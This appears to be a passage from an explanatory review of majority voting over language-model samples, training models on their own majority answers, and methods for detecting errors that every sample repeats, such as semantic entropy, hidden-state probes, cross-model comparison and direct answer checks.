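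Agreement seems more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on his own data, Ding stopped once the samples had reached a consensus, which used about 20 samples per question instead of 50 and left the error rate unchanged. Bahuguna stopped after eight samples if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise drew all 64. This used 63% to 71% of the samples and kept accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote. Early agreement is a good guide to which answer will win a larger vote, even when it is weak evidence that the answer is right.

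### Why reasoning mode shows no clear penalty

Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when Qwen3's reasoning mode is on, so we would expect voting to help less in that mode. It appears to. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four models that reason and 3.5 points for the four that don't.

Althoubi rejects this comparison because a single sample from the reasoning models was already right at least 94.8% of the time, which left far fewer errors to correct. Voting removed 25.0% of the remaining errors for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the other models. On the other four question sets, it removed 16.3% for the reasoning models and 9.1% for the others.

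His explanation is that reasoning has two effects on voting that roughly cancel. When most samples on a problem are right, the vote is almost certain to be right, so the spread of errors matters only on problems where fewer than half the samples are right. Reasoning concentrates the errors on those problems, which makes it harder for the right answer to win, but it also makes such problems less common. Across the ten comparisons within the two Qwen3 models, their average share fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The factor was 1.4 to 1.6 on multiple choice and 3.4 to 6.5 on mathematics.

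A more direct test uses only the problems where one to three of the eight samples were right. The right answer still won the vote on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. One would expect concentrated errors to cause a gap in this direction, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The reasoning models had only 47 to 107 such problems each.

The near match between 25.0% and 24.9% is also weaker evidence than it seems. On 500 problems, a gain of 1.1 points is about six problems, so one or two different votes would change the percentage noticeably. The data show no overall penalty from reasoning mode, but a moderate one could easily go undetected.

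On MATH-500, reasoning was a better use of computing power than voting. One sample from Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was right 94.8% of the time and took about 5,250 tokens, compared with 89.4% and about 9,600 tokens for a vote over eight samples with reasoning off.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

When a vote picks a wrong answer, the error normally affects only that response, but it can become permanent if developers use the vote to train the model. In *test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers train a model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every sample that gave it. This makes the model more likely to give that answer again.

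Training a model towards its most common answer makes it more reliable if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, its share of the samples grows with each round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Once all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the question gives GRPO no signal, so the loop has no natural way to correct the error.

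The training can still work surprisingly well with wrong labels, because of what *TRUER* (2026) calls the "lucky hit" effect. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and makes up 10% of the samples, 5% are right, and the other 85% give various other wrong answers. Those 85% get no reward, as they should, so 85% of the rewards are correct despite the wrong label. But if the most common answer has 50% of the samples and the right answer 30%, as in the opening example, only 20% of the rewards are correct. The effect therefore helps mainly when the model's errors are scattered, and gives little protection against a shared-attractor error.

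In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during such training, with 64 samples per problem. Average accuracy over four mathematics sets rose for all three models, for example from 17.3% to 24.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Most of the improvement came from problems on which the right answer was already winning the vote.

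The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, whose most common answer was already right on most problems. Lin and colleagues describe these problems as going from correct to incorrect, but that can't be literally true of all of them. The trained Llama model still answered correctly 52.1% of the time, and it could not have scored above 46.2% if it had failed completely on 53.8% of the problems.

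The order of events is more informative than the totals. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the final third. Lin and colleagues found that the winning answer changed often between training steps at first, then less and less as one answer took over. Accuracy on the test questions fell only after that, and problems rarely recovered.

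This suggests that training can turn a chance result into a lasting error. When two answers are nearly tied, the wrong one will win some votes by chance. In an ordinary vote, drawing more samples would correct this if the right answer were slightly more probable. But in training, each win raises the wrong answer's probability, and after enough wins it may become the most probable answer.

Two of the proposed remedies try to limit this. Lin and colleagues reduce the rewards while the most common answer keeps changing, and give a small reward to runner-up answers that make up at least a quarter of the samples. These changes, together with a rule that skips some updates on risky problems, cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang, Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions with low agreement. Their method matched or beat the best competing method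 in 24 of 30 tests.

Both methods work mainly on contested questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a model's own samples generally can't show that its most probable answer is wrong. Lin and colleagues slightly reduce the reward on any question where one answer has always dominated, in case that answer is wrong. But the same reduction applies to questions the model has mastered.

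## Can shared errors be detected?

Comparing a model's samples can reveal errors that vary from sample to sample, but not an error that every sample repeats. Detecting a repeated error requires evidence from another source, such as the model's internal calculations, a different model, or a direct check of the answer.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

*Semantic entropy* is a widely used method for detecting errors by comparing samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the samples by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. They then calculate the entropy of the groups' shares, which rises as the samples spread out across groups.

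*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a very small Qwen model was sampled five times on a multiple-choice question. The right answer was B, and the samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The entropy of these answers is 1.92 bits, not far below the maximum of 2.32 for five samples. The high entropy is a useful warning because the token probabilities showed almost no uncertainty when the model wrote D.

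The entropy would have been zero if all five samples had been D, or if all five had been B. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a unanimous error gets the same score as a unanimous right answer. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains, entropy compares an answer with the other answers the model might give, not with the facts. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which they call "confabulations", and an error that recurs in every sample isn't arbitrary in this sense.

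Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues found that for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples but only 0.46 on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two question sets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

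The low scores follow largely from how the errors were chosen. An error counted as self-consistent only if 15 samples all repeated it, so its entropy should be about zero. If it were exactly zero for every such error, no error could have higher entropy than a right answer, and the AUROC would be half the share of right answers that also had zero entropy. A score of 0.46 would then mean that 92% of the right answers had zero entropy and the other 8% were rated more likely to be wrong than the errors.

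*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Errors were included whether or not the samples agreed on them. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy than right ones on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the AUROC was only 0.58. Semantic entropy therefore seems weak on popular misconceptions in general, not just on errors selected for unanimity.

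### Looking for doubt inside the model

Other detectors use information that the final answers don't contain. The table gives Tan and colleagues' AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
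| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus second-model probe, trained on TriviaQA | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Probe plus second-model probe, trained on SciQ | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The token-probability detector averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* points out that the detector could in principle catch a repeated error, if the model assigned a low probability to an answer it always gave. This is hardly possible with a short answer, because a model that writes the same few words every time must assign them a high probability. With a longer answer, low probabilities may only mean that the model could have worded it in several ways.

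To measure self-assessment, the researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of "true". Self-assessment was no better than token probability for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, but did better in most of the other comparisons. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found a rank correlation of 0.19 between GPT-4.1-mini's self-assessment and whether its most common answer was right. The correlation for agreement between samples was 0.31, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

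A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an answer is right. Hidden states are the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. Tan and colleagues trained their probes on the hidden states at the last token of answers already marked right or wrong. Probes therefore need an answer key for training, unlike the other detectors. They may also learn patterns specific to one question set, which is probably why the score on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when the training questions came from TriviaQA.

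The second-model probe applies the same idea to another model. Tan and colleagues give the question and Llama's answer to Qwen2.5-14B, which reads them without writing an answer of its own. They train another probe on Qwen's hidden states and combine the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the one that works best on a separate set of questions. On self-consistent errors, the method raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 when the training and test questions both came from SciQ. It improved the AUROC for all four models on both question sets, by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same set.

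Some of this gain probably comes from using a more knowledgeable model rather than just a different one. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was $\lambda = 1$, so the smaller model's hidden states contributed nothing. Tan and colleagues don't compare the method with simply asking the larger model the question.

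A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 also makes many mistakes. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of right answers would catch about 62% of the self-consistent errors. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If instead only one answer in twenty were a self-consistent error and the rest were right, about three quarters of the answers flagged at that threshold would be right.

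### Weighting votes by confidence

Weighting each sample by its confidence score could also improve a vote. Suppose five of eight samples on the driving problem give the wrong answer, 45, and three give the right one, 40. For 40 to win, its samples' average confidence must be more than 5/3 that of the others. If the averages are 0.9 for 40 and 0.8 for 45, the totals are 2.7 and 4.0, so the wrong answer still wins. If all eight samples give 45, no weighting can change the result.

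Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on the eight combinations of model and mode and the five question sets from the collision-rate study, which makes 280 comparisons. Six methods each used one signal, such as a probe's score, the length of the answer, or the number of hedging words like "maybe". The seventh used a learned combination of all six signals. After correction for the number of comparisons, no method beat a plain vote in any of the 280.

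The weighted vote gave the same answer as the plain one in 98.5% of cases. In the other 1,010 cases, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the rest, weighting added a net total of about 127 right answers out of 65,576, or 0.2 percentage points. Tests on so few changed answers would rarely detect a real benefit of that size, so one may exist, but it would hardly matter in practice. Althoubi took only eight samples per question and didn't test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

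The same score may also need a different weight in different settings. For Qwen3-8B, the learned combination gave the log-probability of the answer a positive weight with reasoning mode off and a negative one with it on. Each weight depends on the other five signals, so the negative weight is not enough to support Althoubi's conclusion that higher confidence in the answer predicts an error when reasoning is on. With agreement already included, for example, confidence could get a negative weight even if confident answers were right more often overall.

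### Would a different model make the same mistake?

Comparing answers from different models can reveal an error that one model always repeats, as long as the other model doesn't make it too. Published figures for how often models share errors range from about 10% to almost 90%, mainly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | Answers compared | What the figure counts | Result | Expected by chance |
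|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Free text, many samples | Share of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors that Llama-3.1-70B also makes consistently | 9.6% | Close to zero |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Four options, one answer per model | Matches when two models are both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace | Three to ten options, one answer per model | Matches when two models are both wrong | 42% | 13% |
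| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Four options, one answer per model | Failing models that choose the same wrong option | 87% | 63% if three models fail |

The same pair of models could have a very low rate of shared errors by one measure and a high rate by another. Suppose model A gives the same wrong answer in every sample on each of 100 questions. Model B, asked once, gets 60 of them right, gives A's wrong answer on 24, and gives a different wrong answer on 16. Kim and colleagues count only the questions both models get wrong, so their measure is 24 out of 40, or 60%. If B gives A's wrong answer in all of its samples on only 10 questions, Tan and colleagues' measure is 10%. Someone who compared one answer from each model would find that they disagree on 76 of A's 100 errors.

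Question format also matters. Wrong answers in free text almost never match by chance, so an overlap of 9.6% is well above chance, even though much lower than 60%.

The 87% from the Colombian law benchmark appears to be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. This measure gives higher figures than comparing models in pairs. If three models guess at random among three wrong options, the most popular option gets 63% of their choices on average, while any two models agree 33% of the time. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) used a similar measure on 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged across these questions from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%.

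Faulty questions may also explain some of the matches in the Colombian benchmark. Several of its hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, and one option read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to choose a more specific option when the right answer was "both" or "none".

In the Colombian paper, a vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, which beat 11 of the models and was about ten points above their average. The paper concludes that voting among models doesn't help because the best single model scored 90.5%, but a user without an answer key may not know which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but fifteen random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence for the paper's claim that the models collectively "know" the answers.

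Models from different companies can share most of their errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. In general, models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. Shared errors make a second model less reliable as a judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because the errors they shared with that model counted as correct.

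Ding tested this across providers on a small scale, comparing GPT-4.1's most common answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. The chance rates in the table account for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Claude model | Questions GPT-4.1 and Claude both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
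| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess over chance is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got six of the questions wrong, including one where every model answered D and the key listed B, so the key may be wrong for some of them. With so few shared errors, the percentages are very rough, but they suggest that models from two providers can confidently give the same wrong answer, at least on hard multiple-choice questions.

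The results for computer programs are more encouraging. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) generated six programs for each of a set of easy programming problems and examined the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved in the same wrong way on 31% of these problems when all six came from GLM4-9B, and on 49% when all six came from Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the share fell to 6%. Any five of those six programs must include some from both models, so the fall shows that these two models seldom make the same mistake.

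Mixing the models also made semantic entropy better at detecting wrong programs. When the entropy threshold was set to accept 5% of the wrong programs, it accepted 40% of the right ones using Qwen3-8B's samples alone and 72% using samples from both models. The benefit was smaller when both models came from the same family. For gpt-oss-120b, adding samples from the smaller model in its family barely changed the correlation between entropy and correctness.

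### Checks that don't depend on agreement

Some answers can be tested directly. Running a program on an input with a known correct output can expose an error even if every sample contains it, but only if the input triggers the error. In one of Wei, Dong and colleagues' examples, a program must remove numbers from the end of a list until it has collected every number from 1 to $k$, and report how many it removed. All three of Qwen3-8B's programs wrongly counted only the removed numbers between 1 and $k$. With the list 3, 1, 2 and $k = 2$, they would give the right answer, 2. With the list 1, 5, 2 and the same $k$, they would also give 2, but the right answer is 3 because the program must also remove the 5 to reach the 1.

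Users rarely have a thorough set of tests for a new task. They can ask a model to write some, but if the model misunderstands the task, its tests may expect the same wrong output that its programs produce. A simpler check for invented package names is to look up each one in the public registry. This catches unregistered names but misses slopsquatted packages, which attackers register under names that models invent.

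Many mathematics answers can be checked by substituting them back into the question. In the driving problem, the whole trip is 120 km and takes three hours. At an average of 45 km/h, it would take only two hours and 40 minutes, so 45 must be wrong. But the check has to start from the original question. If the model misread the return speed as 90 km/h instead of 60 and the check used that speed, the trip would take two hours and 40 minutes, and 45 would pass. Substitution also can't show that an answer is the only solution, or the largest one if the question asks for that, and many problems have no equation to substitute into. No published study seems to have measured how many shared errors substitution catches.

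To check a factual answer against a source, someone has to read the source and compare it with the claim, not just confirm that the source exists. In part of the Colombian benchmark, models without internet access cited specific laws and rulings 5,140 times. A language model classified 53.2% of these citations as correct, 45.2% as pointing to a real source that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% as pointing to a source that didn't exist. A program that checked only whether each source existed would pass 98.4% of the citations, and almost half of those would be wrong.

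Giving a model access to sources reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. The Colombian paper cites Magesh and colleagues' study of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.
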